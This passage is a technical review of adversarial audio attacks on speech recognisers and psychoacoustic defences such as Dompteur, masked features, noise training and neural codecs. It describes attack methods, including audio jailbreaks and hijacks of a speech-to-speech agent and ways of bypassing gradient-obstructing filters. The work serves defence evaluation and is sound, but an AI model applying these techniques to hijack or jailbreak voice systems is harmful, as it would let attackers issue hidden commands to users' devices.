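At every learning rate, the successful attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0 were quieter on average than those on Kaldi. At the two smaller rates, this may only be because attacks on the difficult recordings failed and so were left out of the average. That can't explain the difference at a rate of 1, where nearly every attack succeeded. At Φ = 3, both averages include all 50 recordings, and the attacks on Dompteur were still 3.18 dB quieter.

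A likely reason is that the adaptive attack does not change any component that the filter would delete. Against Kaldi, large steps add noise everywhere, even where it does little to help the attacker. Eisenhofer and colleagues write that attacks on Dompteur were more distorted than the baselines in all configurations. This is true when comparing the quietest attack on each recording, but not when comparing attacks at the same learning rate.

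The difference of 2.44 dB comes mostly from recordings on which the smallest learning rate no longer worked. It succeeded on all 50 recordings against Kaldi, but on only 31 against Dompteur at Φ = 0, with a mean of 6.03 dB. For the overall mean to be 3.36 dB, the other 19 recordings must have averaged about −1 dB or less. On those, the attacker had to use a larger learning rate, which added more noise. A search that got stuck less often could therefore narrow the gap.

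SNRseg doesn't account for masking, so these results don't establish that the attacks at Φ = 0 were as hard to hear as those on Kaldi. Only the listening test can show how noticeable they were.

### What no successes in 50 attempts means

At Φ = 14, Eisenhofer and colleagues found no working attack, and they caution that other recordings might still produce one. Statistics gives an idea of how often. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that an operation without complications so far isn't an operation without risk. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about

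$$\frac{3}{n},$$

provided that n is greater than 30. With 50 recordings, this gives 6%. If attacks really worked on 6% of such recordings, all 50 would still fail about one time in 20. At a true rate of 2%, they would all fail more than a third of the time.

The four attempts on each recording use the same speech and the same target, so an attack that fails at one learning rate is more likely to fail at the others. Counting them as 200 independent failures would give a misleadingly low limit of 1.5%.

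The results also can't show that a margin of 14 dB is safer than one of 12 dB. The two successes in 50 attacks at 12 dB are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.5% to 14%, which overlaps with the range for no successes at 14 dB. If the two margins were equally strong and two of the 100 attacks worked, both would fall in the 12 dB group by chance about one time in four. The larger margin did, however, add 26 errors on ordinary speech.

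Low success rates matter because attackers can choose their carrier recording. If attacks worked on 2% of recordings, an attacker who tried 50 new ones would have a 64% chance of at least one success. A defender who wants to rule out attacks would need a much larger test. Dompteur has a more modest aim, for which the loudness of the rare successes matters as much as how often they occur. The evidence on loudness at 12 and 13 dB consists of four attacks, all with an SNRseg below −11 dB.

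The limit of 6% also applies only to this attack, this target text and recordings like these. A stronger attack could succeed more often on the same files.

### Music and birdsong

An attacker doesn't need to hide a command in speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 pieces of music and 50 recordings of birds, again keeping the quietest success from the four learning rates:

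| System attacked | Birdsong: successes | Birdsong: mean SNRseg | Music: successes | Music: mean SNRseg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, without hiding | 50 of 50 | 11.83 dB | 45 of 50 | 23.26 dB |
| Kaldi, with hiding | 5 of 50 | 17.76 dB | 3 of 50 | 28.06 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 9.58 dB | 50 of 50 | 26.35 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 31 of 50 | −2.15 dB | 45 of 50 | 16.03 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 5 of 50 | −12.25 dB | 3 of 50 | 1.94 dB |

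At a margin of 12 dB, the results resemble those for speech. Few attacks worked, and SNRseg fell by 24.08 dB for birdsong and 21.32 dB for music compared with Kaldi without hiding. The fall for speech was 21.42 dB. The birdsong and music averages again come from only five and three successful attacks, respectively.

With music, removing only inaudible sound (Φ = 0) helped the attacker. The attack succeeded on all 50 pieces, five more than against unmodified Kaldi, and the average perturbation was 3.09 dB quieter. The real difference in loudness may be larger, because Kaldi's average leaves out the five pieces on which the attack failed, and those would probably have needed louder perturbations. Eisenhofer and colleagues don't explain the result. Perhaps the filter deletes faint parts of the music that would otherwise interfere with the command, but nobody has tested this.

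Music also remained a good carrier at a moderate margin (Φ = 6). The attack worked on 45 pieces, as many as without the defence, and the perturbations were only 7.23 dB louder, compared with increases of 10.51 dB for speech and 13.98 dB for birdsong.

According to Eisenhofer and colleagues, the absolute amount of noise was similar for all three carriers, even though the SNRseg at Φ = 12 was 1.94 dB for music and averaged −15.62 dB for speech. They attribute the higher values for music to its wider range of energy. Pauses in speech probably contribute to the difference too. In the invented recording above, replacing the pause with music as strong as the vowel would raise the SNRseg from −10 to 10 dB without changing the perturbation. The figures are therefore useful for comparing defences on one kind of carrier, but not for comparing the noise in different carriers.

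The hidden attacks on Kaldi succeeded surprisingly rarely, five times in birdsong and three times in music. In 2018, Schönherr and colleagues failed only nine times in 100 with music, even at zero tolerance. They allowed up to 5,000 rounds instead of 2,000 and used different target texts, which may explain part of the difference. With so few successes, the averages for hidden attacks are a weak baseline for these two carriers.

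### Longer and shorter commands

The length of the target text also affects how loud an attack has to be. Eisenhofer and colleagues call the number of phones per second of audio the target phone rate. They tested rates from 1 to 20 with texts of different lengths from the *Wall Street Journal* collection, running 20 attacks of at most 1,000 rounds each at every rate. All 400 attacks were on Dompteur at Φ = 0.

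SNRseg fell as the phone rate rose and levelled off above about 12 phones per second. This makes sense because an attacker who has to fit more speech sounds into the same time must change the audio more. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that the rate of 4.8 in their main experiment was adequate.

The result also suggests that attackers could face an easier case than the main experiment. "Unlock the front door" has about 15 phones, so it needs only 3 per second in a five-second recording. An attacker can lower the rate further by choosing a longer carrier. Since lower rates allowed quieter attacks at Φ = 0, short commands might also succeed more often or more quietly at Φ = 12. The phone-rate experiment didn't cover the larger margins, so it can't show how much an attacker would gain there.

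### Limiting the frequency range alone

In a last experiment, Eisenhofer and colleagues switched off the psychoacoustic filter and attacked six models that had only a band-pass filter. They used 20 speech recordings and at most 1,000 rounds:

| Band | Successful attacks | Mean SNRseg |
|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 7.82 dB |
| 300–5,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 7.55 dB |
| 300–3,000 Hz | 11 of 20 | 7.27 dB |
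| 500–7,000 Hz | 20 of 20 | 8.45 dB |
| 500–5,000 Hz | 17 of 20 | 7.90 dB |
| 500–3,000 Hz | 12 of 20 | 7.39 dB |

Narrowing the band hardly changed the loudness of the successful attacks. The attacker knew the limits and moved the perturbation inside them. All six averages are higher than the main experiment's 5.80 dB for Kaldi without hiding, although the different numbers of recordings and rounds make that comparison unreliable. Cutting off everything above 3,000 Hz did reduce the number of successes, to 11 and 12 out of 20.

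The rise in loudness in the main experiment comes from the psychoacoustic filter, not from the band-pass filter that accompanies it. The model limited to 300 to 3,000 Hz and Dompteur at Φ = 6 are almost equally accurate on ordinary speech, with WERs of 6.40% and 6.45%. Against the narrow band, 55% of attacks succeeded, at an average of 7.27 dB. Against Dompteur, 92% succeeded, at −4.71 dB. The narrow band therefore stopped more attacks, but those that worked were about 12 dB quieter. Part of the gap in success rates may arise because the attacks on the narrow band had only half as many rounds. With 20 recordings, the true success rate for the narrow band could also lie anywhere from roughly 30 to 77%.

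## Masking in end-to-end recognisers, and noise in place of removal

Shah and Raj tried psychoacoustic filtering on a more modern recogniser than Dompteur. They trained Conformers, end-to-end networks with 13 million parameters, on the 960 hours of speech in LibriSpeech. The filter was part of the feature computation, so it processed the training recordings and the input in the same way. It had no margin or band-pass filter, so the closest version of Dompteur has Φ = 0.

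### Two pairs of features

Shah and Raj trained a separate Conformer for each way of computing features and otherwise changed as little as possible. LogSpec, the simplest, takes the logarithm of the strength of each component of the short-time Fourier transform. FreqMask sets every masked component to zero and then takes cube roots. GammSpec pools the components into 80 gammatone bands, which imitate how different places in the inner ear respond to sound, and takes cube roots. GammFreqMask does the same but sets masked bands to zero before taking the cube roots.

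GammSpec and GammFreqMask differ only in the mask, so they give the cleaner comparison. LogSpec and FreqMask also differ in the next step, where one uses a logarithm and the other a cube root.

The table adds LogMelSpec, the mel-scale features that Whisper uses, and DoGSpec, a new feature without a mask. For noise, it gives the number of percentage points by which the WER rose on a benchmark of noisy and distorted speech. The last two columns show the results of Qin and colleagues' masked attack on ten recordings. A lower signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a louder attack:

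| Feature | Mask | WER on ordinary speech | Increase with noise | SNR of the attack | WER against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogSpec | no | 4.66% | 21.93 | 15.0 dB | 3.68% |
| FreqMask | yes | 5.71% | 26.75 | 10.8 dB | 19.12% |
| GammSpec | no | 4.65% | 20.02 | 15.2 dB | 13.24% |
| GammFreqMask | yes | 5.02% | 22.21 | 10.1 dB | 7.35% |
| LogMelSpec | no | 5.25% | 23.73 | 21.3 dB | 6.62% |
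| DoGSpec | no | 5.27% | 21.03 | 8.6 dB | 0.00% |

Masking made the attack louder in both pairs, by 4.2 and 5.1 dB, or roughly three times the energy. Hidden attacks on Kaldi and adaptive attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, all 50 of which succeeded, differed by a similar 5.35 dB, although this was measured in SNRseg.

The choice of feature mattered even more than the mask. Replacing LogMelSpec with LogSpec worsened the attacker's result by 6.3 dB without removing any masked sound. The 10.5 dB difference between FreqMask and the usual LogMelSpec therefore overstates the effect of the mask, because more than half of it came from dropping the mel bands.

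Ten recordings are too few to say whether masking made the attack fail more often. The published error rates all fit a total of 136 target words. If that total is right, the mask raised the number of wrong words from 5 to 26 in one pair and lowered it from 18 to 10 in the other. Two attacks that left the original sentence in place could account for all 26, since targets would average about 14 words. Shah and Raj also suspect that abrupt jumps in the FreqMask computation obstructed the attacker's gradients.

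### Untargeted attacks and ordinary noise

Masking didn't help against an untargeted attack. The attacker could add any perturbation up to a fixed SNR, and Shah and Raj measured how far the WER rose above its level on ordinary speech. GammSpec and GammFreqMask did about equally well, and LogSpec did much better than FreqMask. DoGSpec did best and LogMelSpec worst.

A likely reason is that this attack limits the perturbation's energy but not its audibility, so the attacker can put the whole perturbation into components that the mask keeps. The step after the mask can't explain the ranking by itself. The best feature in this test uses a cube root and the worst uses a logarithm, but LogSpec, which came second, also uses a logarithm.

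On ordinary speech, the mask raised the WER by 8% in the pair with gammatone bands and 23% in the pair without them. For Dompteur without its band-pass filter, the increase at Φ = 0 was 10%. The mask raised the WER more on LibriSpeech's harder test set, where Shah and Raj used a language model in decoding: from 5.62 to 6.32% with gammatone bands (12%) and from 5.82 to 7.85% without them (35%).

FreqMask may lose more because it deletes too much. It lets every component, not just the peaks, mask its neighbours. If ten neighbouring components would each set the threshold at 40 dB on their own, adding their energies raises it to 50 dB, and FreqMask deletes audible sound between those levels. GammFreqMask has only 80 bands to add up, so its error is probably smaller.

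The harm from masking was clearer in noise. The benchmark, Speech Robust Bench, contains more than 100 kinds of noise and distortion, including background sounds, echoes, distant microphones and unfamiliar accents. The mask added 2.19 percentage points to the increase in WER in the gammatone pair and 4.82 in the other. Andronic and colleagues had similarly found that mp3 compression raised the error rate at every noise level they tried. In both experiments, background noise may have raised the computed threshold above faint speech sounds, as it might in Dompteur.

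### Suppressing neighbouring frequencies

Targeted attacks had to be loudest against DoGSpec, although it has no hearing threshold and deletes nothing. It imitates lateral suppression, a hearing effect in which sound at one frequency weakens the response to neighbouring frequencies. According to Shah and Raj, even a sound too faint to hear can have this effect.

"DoG" stands for "difference of gammatones". For each band, the software takes a normal gammatone filter G₁ and a wider one, G_α, with the same centre. It scales each filter so that its values add up to 1, subtracts the wide filter from the normal one, and rescales the result:

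$$D = \frac{G_1 - G_\alpha}{\text{sum of the positive values of } G_1 - G_\alpha}$$

An invented band with five frequencies shows the effect:

| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 4 | Frequency 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal filter | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| wide filter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| difference | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| after rescaling | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 | −0.5 |

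A sound of strength 10 at the middle frequency gives an output of 7.5. Adding a second sound of strength 6 at frequency 5 lowers the output to 4.5. A sound equally strong at all five frequencies gives zero. The feature therefore measures how much a frequency stands out from its neighbours, and a perturbation spread evenly across them mostly cancels out. This may be why attacks had to be louder, but Shah and Raj didn't test this explanation.

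Every targeted attack on the Conformer with DoGSpec produced the exact target text. DoGSpec's only benefit was that the attack noise had to be louder, by 6.6 dB compared with GammSpec. Its 1.5 dB lead over GammFreqMask is too small to mean much with ten recordings. In a larger network, a 104-million-parameter Branchformer, replacing LogMelSpec with DoGSpec lowered the attack's SNR from 25.1 to 13.6 dB.

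DoGSpec takes no longer to compute than LogMelSpec and was about as accurate on LibriSpeech. It did somewhat worse on other speech. Replacing LogMelSpec with DoGSpec raised the WER from 7.52% to 8.21% on TED talks and from 6.11% to 6.19% on Spanish audiobooks, and noise added more errors with DoGSpec on both.

An attack can therefore become louder for reasons other than the removal of inaudible sound. When attacks must be louder to fool a filtered recogniser, the filter's hearing model may account for only part of the increase.

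### Training on noise below the threshold

Instead of removing inaudible sound, a developer can fill the region below the hearing threshold with random noise during training and leave the correct output unchanged. Responding to sound in that region then causes errors, so the network learns to ignore it. After training, the input needs no filter.

The very small network from before, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows the difference. If a filter keeps x₂ at zero, w₂ stays at its random starting value of 0.3. Suppose instead that x₂ is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of s², unrelated to the correct answer. The average squared error then grows by

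$$w_2^2 \, s^2.$$

With s = 10, a weight of 0.3 adds 9 to the error. Training can avoid this only by shrinking w₂, so an attacker who later sets x₂ to 10 gains little.

Ignoring random noise is much easier than ignoring an attack, however. In a linear network with d inputs and weights w, noise of typical size s at every input moves the output by about s‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Most of the individual effects cancel out. An attacker who has the same total energy can make them all push in one direction and move the output by

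$$\sqrt{d} \cdot s\,\lVert w \rVert.$$

A five-second recording has 80,000 samples, so √d is about 283, and the attacker could match the effect of the random noise with a perturbation 49 dB weaker.

Speech recognisers aren't linear, but in practice they too are much more sensitive to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. Prescott and colleagues added random noise to Whisper's input, changing no sample by more than 0.02 on a scale where the loudest sample is 1. This raised the WER from 5.25% to 6.14%, while an untargeted attack with the same limit raised it to 95.52%. *There is more than one kind of robustness* likewise describes successful attacks on Whisper at an SNR of 35 to 45 dB, despite Whisper's tolerance of random noise. Noise training must therefore also reduce sensitivity to carefully chosen perturbations, and only attacks can show whether it does.

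### A speech-to-speech agent trained with noise

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, applied the idea to an agent that listens and talks at the same time. The agent follows the design of Moshi, a speech-to-speech dialogue model. A codec turns the incoming sound into 12.5 frames per second, each a list of 512 numbers, and replaces every frame with a combination of entries from fixed codebooks. A network with 7 billion parameters produces the reply from these codes.

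Shamsaie and Modarressi added noise in two places during training. In the audio, the strength of the noise followed the MPEG-1 hearing threshold, so components with a high threshold received more. In the codec, further noise changed the 512 numbers before the codebook step, mostly in the directions in which speech normally varies around the codebook entries. They also penalised the agent for reacting differently to the clean and noisy versions:

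$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dialogue}} + 4 \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{noisy})$$

The first term is the usual training error. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the agent gives each possible continuation the same probability in both versions, and grows as the probabilities differ more. Training took about 1.4 times as long as usual, compared with 3.4 times for adversarial training, which computes attacks throughout training and teaches the network to resist them.

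The audio noise exceeds the limit that shapes it in about 37% of components, because the noise is Gaussian and its average power in each component equals the limit.

The white-box attacker knew the defence and could run 1,000 rounds from each of five starting points. In a hijack, the agent had to give a response that the attacker chose, and in a mute attack it had to stay almost silent for ten seconds. A jailbreak used a short piece of altered audio before a harmful request to make the agent comply:

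| Training | Hijack | Mute | Jailbreak | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 7.4% |
| plain Gaussian noise | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.0% | 8.3% |
| adversarial training | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 8.9% |
| threshold-shaped and codec noise | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 7.7% |

The WER here comes from using Whisper to transcribe what are apparently the agent's own replies. It measures how clearly the agent speaks, not how well it understands the user, so it isn't comparable with Dompteur's accuracy.

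The hearing threshold explains only part of the improvement. When Shamsaie and Modarressi left out the threshold-shaped noise but kept the codec noise and the penalty, hijacks succeeded 14.9% of the time, so those two achieved most of the reduction from 91.7% without any model of hearing. Replacing the shaped codec noise with noise equally strong in every direction gave a success rate of 13.6%, and dropping the penalty gave 12.7%. They didn't report results for a model with threshold-shaped noise alone.

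The limit on each component of a perturbation in these attacks ranged from 20 dB below the hearing threshold to the threshold itself (0 dB). The 8.3% rate is for the 0 dB limit. How often louder attacks would succeed is unknown. Eisenhofer and colleagues, by contrast, let their attacker be as loud as necessary.

The true rate below the threshold could also be higher. Rounding to codebook entries has no useful gradient, so the attacker computed gradients as if that step left the numbers unchanged. Prescott and colleagues found that attacks using this shortcut made little progress against several neural codecs, including Mimi, Moshi's codec. Attacks that used a smoother approximation of the codebook step caused far more errors, particularly when the codec had few codebooks. Attacks using the shortcut hijacked nine in ten conversations with the undefended agent, but the shortcut may have missed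 attacks that would have worked on the defended one.

### Ordinary noise augmentation

Many developers already add noise to training recordings so that their recognisers work in noisy places. They use audible sounds such as music and traffic and don't calculate hearing thresholds. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested whether this also protects against adversarial attacks.

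They trained four end-to-end recognisers on 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: with unchanged recordings, with recordings played up to 5% slower or faster, and with speed changes plus background noise and echoes. One recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0, which had already learned from a large amount of other speech. Two were sequence-to-sequence models with different vocabularies and language models, and the last was a transformer. For each of the 12 models, Pizzi and colleagues ran 300 of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks, which keep the perturbation small but don't use masking. The table gives the share of successful attacks and their mean SNRseg:

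| Recogniser | Unchanged recordings | Speed changes | Speed changes, noise and echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 100.0% at 18.54 dB | 99.6% at 14.08 dB | 100.0% at 18.28 dB |
| sequence-to-sequence 1 | 88.3% at 9.34 dB | 86.0% at 9.47 dB | 74.0% at 6.69 dB |
| sequence-to-sequence 2 | 98.3% at 19.37 dB | 99.6% at 18.84 dB | 96.0% at 15.93 dB |
| transformer | 100.0% at 28.89 dB | 100.0% at 27.23 dB | 100.0% at 27.59 dB |

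Compared with unchanged recordings, the full treatment made attacks 0.26 to 3.44 dB louder on all four recognisers. These increases are similar in size to the 2.44 dB difference between attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0 and attacks on Kaldi without hiding. The success rate fell clearly on only one recogniser, where about three in four attacks still worked.

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves robustness to attacks. Their results for speed changes alone, in the middle column, weaken this conclusion because the full treatment also included those changes. Adding noise and echoes to the speed changes made attacks 2.78 and 2.91 dB louder on the two sequence-to-sequence models, but 4.20 dB quieter on wav2vec 2.0 and 0.36 dB quieter on the transformer. Pizzi and colleagues also suggest that some of the benefit may come from more varied training data, whatever the variation.

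The two sequence-to-sequence models also improved most on noisy speech, where their WER fell from 19.52% to 11.51% and from 21.08% to 14.35%. The other two improved by about one percentage point or less. On ordinary speech, the full treatment made the sequence-to-sequence models slightly less accurate and the other two slightly more accurate.

### What each method guarantees

Removing a component of the audio guarantees that changes to it can't affect the transcription, regardless of the network or the attacker's skill. The attacker can still change everything the filter keeps.

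Training on noise doesn't guarantee that inaudible sound can't affect the network. The sound still reaches the network, which has only learned to respond to it less. But the developer doesn't have to filter the input, so an error in the computed masking threshold can't delete a faint consonant.

Shamsaie and Modarressi do prove a limited guarantee for a second version of their agent. It processes 1,000 noisy copies of each input and chooses the most common type of response. If that type has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, no change in the codec's numbers smaller than

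$$R = \sigma \cdot z(p)$$

can alter the choice. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and z(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The distance R takes into account that the noise is stronger in some directions than in others.

Even when all 1,000 copies agree, p could be slightly below 1. A response type with a true probability of 0.9931 would still win all 1,000 votes about 0.1% of the time, so at 99.9% confidence the agent can only conclude that p is at least 0.9931. With σ = 0.25, this gives a maximum radius of 0.25 · 2.46 ≈ 0.616.

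Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate that this radius corresponds to a perturbation about 26 dB below the hearing threshold, or one-twentieth of the amplitude allowed at the threshold. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any of the attacks they tested, which were 0 to 20 dB below the threshold. The decibel figure is only an estimate because they measured how strongly the codec reacts to sound on sample recordings and didn't prove an upper limit.

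Nobody has compared removal and noise training on the same recogniser with the same attacker. Combining them would probably add little below the threshold, because an input filter would remove most of the noise before the network could learn from it. Above the threshold, noise training could still help, but the mixed results of Pizzi and colleagues suggest the benefit would depend on the recogniser.

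Since Shah and Raj's study in 2024, no published work appears to have retrained a more recent recogniser on psychoacoustically filtered speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) compares eight defences for a small version of Whisper. Four are forms of adversarial training and four process the input, one of them with a low-pass filter, but none removes masked sound. The study's own attack, which rebuilds the recording as altered speech, kept the WER between 57 and 79% against all eight. Much of the alteration is probably in the audible parts of the speech, which a filter at Φ = 0 would not remove.

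## Whether the test attacks were strong enough

All 50 attacks on Dompteur failed at Φ = 14. Either no reasonably quiet recording would have produced the target text, or one existed and the search didn't find it. If the search failed because the defence obstructed its gradients, the defence only looks strong, and a better search could break it.

With no limit on loudness, a working file should always exist, even if it is just a recording of the spoken command. A better search would therefore weaken the case for Dompteur only if it found working files quieter than the ones in the experiment.

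A better search can only help the attacker on any one recording, so the published success counts are minimums, and the quietest attack found on each recording may not be the quietest possible. For example, Carlini and Wagner changed only the quantity that their attack minimised, and the average perturbation on the same recogniser fell by 7 dB, from −31 to −38 dB, although the quieter attacks worked reliably only with a simpler decoding method.

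### How the attacker handles the filter

Gradient descent works backwards from the network's output to the audio. Let ∇T(n,k) be the gradient for a component after filtering and ∇S(n,k) the gradient for the same component before filtering. The adaptive attacker of Eisenhofer and colleagues sets the gradient to zero outside the 200 to 7,000 Hz band and computes

$$\nabla S(n,k) = \nabla T(n,k) \cdot M(n,k),$$

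where M is the filter's mask of zeros and ones. The gradient passes unchanged through every component that the filter keeps and becomes zero for every component that it deletes.

This rule is correct for small changes. Suppose the filter deletes a 40 dB component because the cut-off is 45.7 dB. Raising the component to 41 dB makes no difference to the network, so a gradient of zero is accurate. But raising it to 46 dB, about double the amplitude, would carry it past the cut-off, and the network would receive it at full strength. The gradient is zero all the way up to the cut-off, so it gives the optimiser no reason to keep raising the component. With Φ = 12, the cut-off is 57.7 dB, and the component would need nearly eight times its original amplitude to pass it.

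A component can still cross the cut-off by accident. Frames overlap and neighbouring frequencies leak into each other, so changing one component also alters others nearby. Larger steps make accidental crossings more likely.

The gradient also leaves out how added sound changes the thresholds, so the optimiser cannot account for this. In the simplified formulas from Qin and colleagues, a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz sets the threshold at 1,170 Hz to 45.7 dB. If the attacker raises the tone to 76 dB, that threshold rises to 54.0 dB, and the filter deletes a 50 dB component there that it would previously have kept. The deletion helps the attacker if the component belonged to the original speech and interfered with the command, but hurts if it was part of the perturbation.

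According to the instructions Eisenhofer and colleagues published with their code, the attack recomputes the hearing thresholds only after a set number of steps, when it also decodes the audio. Between updates, the search uses thresholds that no longer quite match the recording. More frequent updates would keep the thresholds accurate but wouldn't supply the missing information, because a small change in a threshold usually doesn't change the mask at all.

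### Reasons to trust the result

The attack can work through the filter. It succeeded on every recording at margins of 0 and 3 dB, where the hard cut-off was already in place, so the filter does not fully block the optimisation.

The attacker also had four learning rates and an easy target. Eisenhofer and colleagues plotted the WER, measured against the target, over 2,000 rounds and found that it levelled off, so running the same attack for longer would probably have achieved little.

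Untargeted attacks on the recognisers of Shah and Raj provide some indirect evidence that masking did not badly obstruct the gradients. If it had, the recognisers with a mask should have looked more robust, but one did about as well as its unmasked counterpart and the other did worse. However, an untargeted attack only has to cause errors, so it can probably succeed with poorer gradients than a targeted one.

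### Signs of a stuck search

A levelled-off error rate is weak evidence that the attacks were strong enough, because the error rate also levels off when a search has no useful gradient. The results at different learning rates are more informative. Against unmodified Kaldi without hiding, the attack succeeded on 49 or 50 recordings at every rate. Against Dompteur at Φ = 6, it succeeded on 10 recordings at the smallest rate, then on 22, 42 and 43 as the rate increased. Hard cut-offs would produce this pattern, since only a large step can jump over them. Another possible explanation is that small steps cover too little distance when the attack needs a loud perturbation.

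The few successes at the largest margins also suggest that the test attacks were too weak. At both Φ = 12 and Φ = 13, one attack worked at a learning rate of 0.5 and another, on a different recording, worked at a rate of 1. In each of these four cases, the other three searches on the same recording failed even though a successful attack existed. Searches that fail this often when a solution exists have probably missed other solutions too.

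The steady fall in successful attacks as the margin Φ grows doesn't show whether the defence is robust or only obstructs the attack's gradient, because both effects would increase with the margin. A larger Φ deletes more components, which leaves less sound for the attacker to use and also sets more of the gradient to zero.

Another weakness is that the main experiment, which compared margins, used only one target, "send secret financial report". This sentence contains several weak consonants, such as "s" and "f", which a large margin may delete unless the attacker makes them loud, so a different command might be easier. The experiment on phone rates varied the target text, but its published results don't compare margins. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may work with other combinations of recording and target, and they call for research on new attack strategies.

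Shah and Raj suspected that abrupt jumps in FreqMask had hindered their own attack, though their ten recordings are weak evidence for this. Dompteur's filter has the same kind of jumps.

### What happened to compression defences

Compression poses a similar problem for attackers, because rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner got around this in their attack through mp3 by computing gradients as if the encoder left the audio unchanged. They write that individual steps are probably wrong but the errors average out over many steps. The resulting attacks survived compression but needed about 15 dB more distortion. Starting from their average of −31 dB, that would raise the perturbation's peak amplitude from one thirty-fifth of the recording's to roughly one-sixth. They give no success rate for this test.

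A defence only made attacks louder, though it had seemed to destroy them. Dompteur aims only to make attacks louder, but the result also shows that an attacker can make progress with a gradient that is technically wrong. Eisenhofer and colleagues used the technically correct gradient and report no tests with a substitute.

The choice of substitute can change the conclusion, as Prescott and colleagues found with neural codecs. These codecs round in stages, with each codebook encoding what the previous ones left over, so using fewer codebooks removes more detail. When the attacker ignored the codec, a medium number of codebooks worked best, because fewer damaged the speech and more preserved the perturbation.

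They then tested an adaptive attacker who used the same shortcut as Carlini and Wagner, treating the codec as if it changed nothing, and who averaged gradients over eight slightly noisy copies of the input. The table shows Whisper's WER against the true text for three codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, and for mp3. The limit is the largest change the attacker could make to any sample, on a scale where the loudest sample is 1:

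| Limit | No defence | mp3 | EnCodec | DAC | Mimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 76.78% | 59.15% | 7.10% | 7.03% | 7.04% |
| 0.01 | 82.09% | 104.69% | 11.15% | 8.70% | 10.77% |
| 0.02 | 95.52% | 107.46% | 24.66% | 16.09% | 23.15% |

An earlier result gives reason to doubt the codecs' excellent results here. With a limit of only 0.001, an attacker who ignored the codecs had raised the WER to between 8.94 and 11.07%. An attacker who knew about them and could make changes five times as large should not do worse. The shortcut evidently worked poorly against the codecs, although it worked well against mp3, which offered no visible protection at the two higher limits.

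Prescott and colleagues confirmed this by tracking the quantity the attack was trying to increase. With the shortcut, it changed only modestly, even at the larger limits. They then replaced the codec's choice of the nearest codebook entry with an average that gives nearer entries more weight. Suppose the entries are 0 and 10. The real codec turns both 4 and 4.1 into 0, so the gradient is zero, whereas the average rises slightly when the input does. They used this approximation only to compute the attack and always measured the result on the real codec.

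The optimiser now made much more progress. At a limit of 0.005, the WER was substantially higher with small and medium numbers of codebooks, and the advantage of a medium number largely disappeared. In most cases the WER fell or levelled off as the number of codebooks grew. A developer relying on the first test would have chosen a setting with no special resistance to a better attack. Even this attack may not be the strongest possible, because Prescott and colleagues used the same fixed schedule for sharpening the average with every codec.

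Dompteur probably obstructs gradients less than a neural codec does. Its filter leaves the components it keeps unchanged, so the attacker has accurate gradients for them, while a codec rounds everything. But Prescott and colleagues show that full knowledge of a defence doesn't guarantee a strong attack, and nobody has published an attack on Dompteur that uses a smooth approximation of its cut-off.

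### What a convincing test would include

The tests on Dompteur meet some of the standards that these studies suggest:

| Check | Tests on Dompteur |
|---|---|
| The attacker knows the whole system | yes |
| The attacker can be as loud as necessary | yes |
| Several learning rates | yes, four |
| Progress of the search over time | yes, as WER per round |
| A smooth approximation of the filter, with the final test on the real one | not reported |
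| Several starting points for each recording | not reported |
| Attacks that need no gradients from the defended system | not reported |
| Varied target texts at large margins | not reported |
| A simple comparison at the same loudness | not reported |

Attacks that don't use the defended system's gradients are a useful check because a hard cut-off can make those gradients misleading. For instance, an evaluator could compute altered recordings on a different recogniser and play them to the defended one. Such attacks are normally weaker than direct ones, so if they succeed where the direct attack fails, the direct attack is flawed.

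Prescott and colleagues used random noise as a baseline to show what the optimisation contributes, but noise would hardly ever produce a chosen sentence. For Dompteur, a better baseline would be a person speaking the command over the carrier. The two successful attacks at Φ = 12 had an average SNRseg of −15.62 dB. If Dompteur also transcribed a plainly spoken command at that level, the attack would have gained nothing over speaking. That could mean either that the defence works well or that the optimisation was weak.

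A curve of success against loudness would also reveal the effect of a better search at low margins, where every attack already works.

### Black-box attackers and loudspeakers

Eisenhofer and colleagues didn't test black-box attacks on Dompteur. They expect that existing ones could succeed but would be much noisier than the adaptive attack, because the filter removes inaudible changes no matter how the attacker computed them. They add that some black-box attacks alter the sound so much that people can make out the hidden command once someone tells them about it.

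The first part of this argument holds for changes that stay below the threshold. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021), for example, describes a black-box attack based on frequency masking and tests it against WaveGuard. An accurate filter would delete most of the perturbation. The comparison with the adaptive attack is less certain. White-box attackers normally do better than black-box attackers because they have gradients, but this advantage shrinks if the filter makes the gradients uninformative.

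Some newer black-box attacks don't rely on faint noise. *SMACK* (2023) changes properties of the speech itself, such as its prosody (rhythm and melody). The study reports that these attacks evaded state-of-the-art defences and sounded more natural to listeners than conventional ones. A filter at Φ = 0 shouldn't remove a change in melody, since people can hear it.

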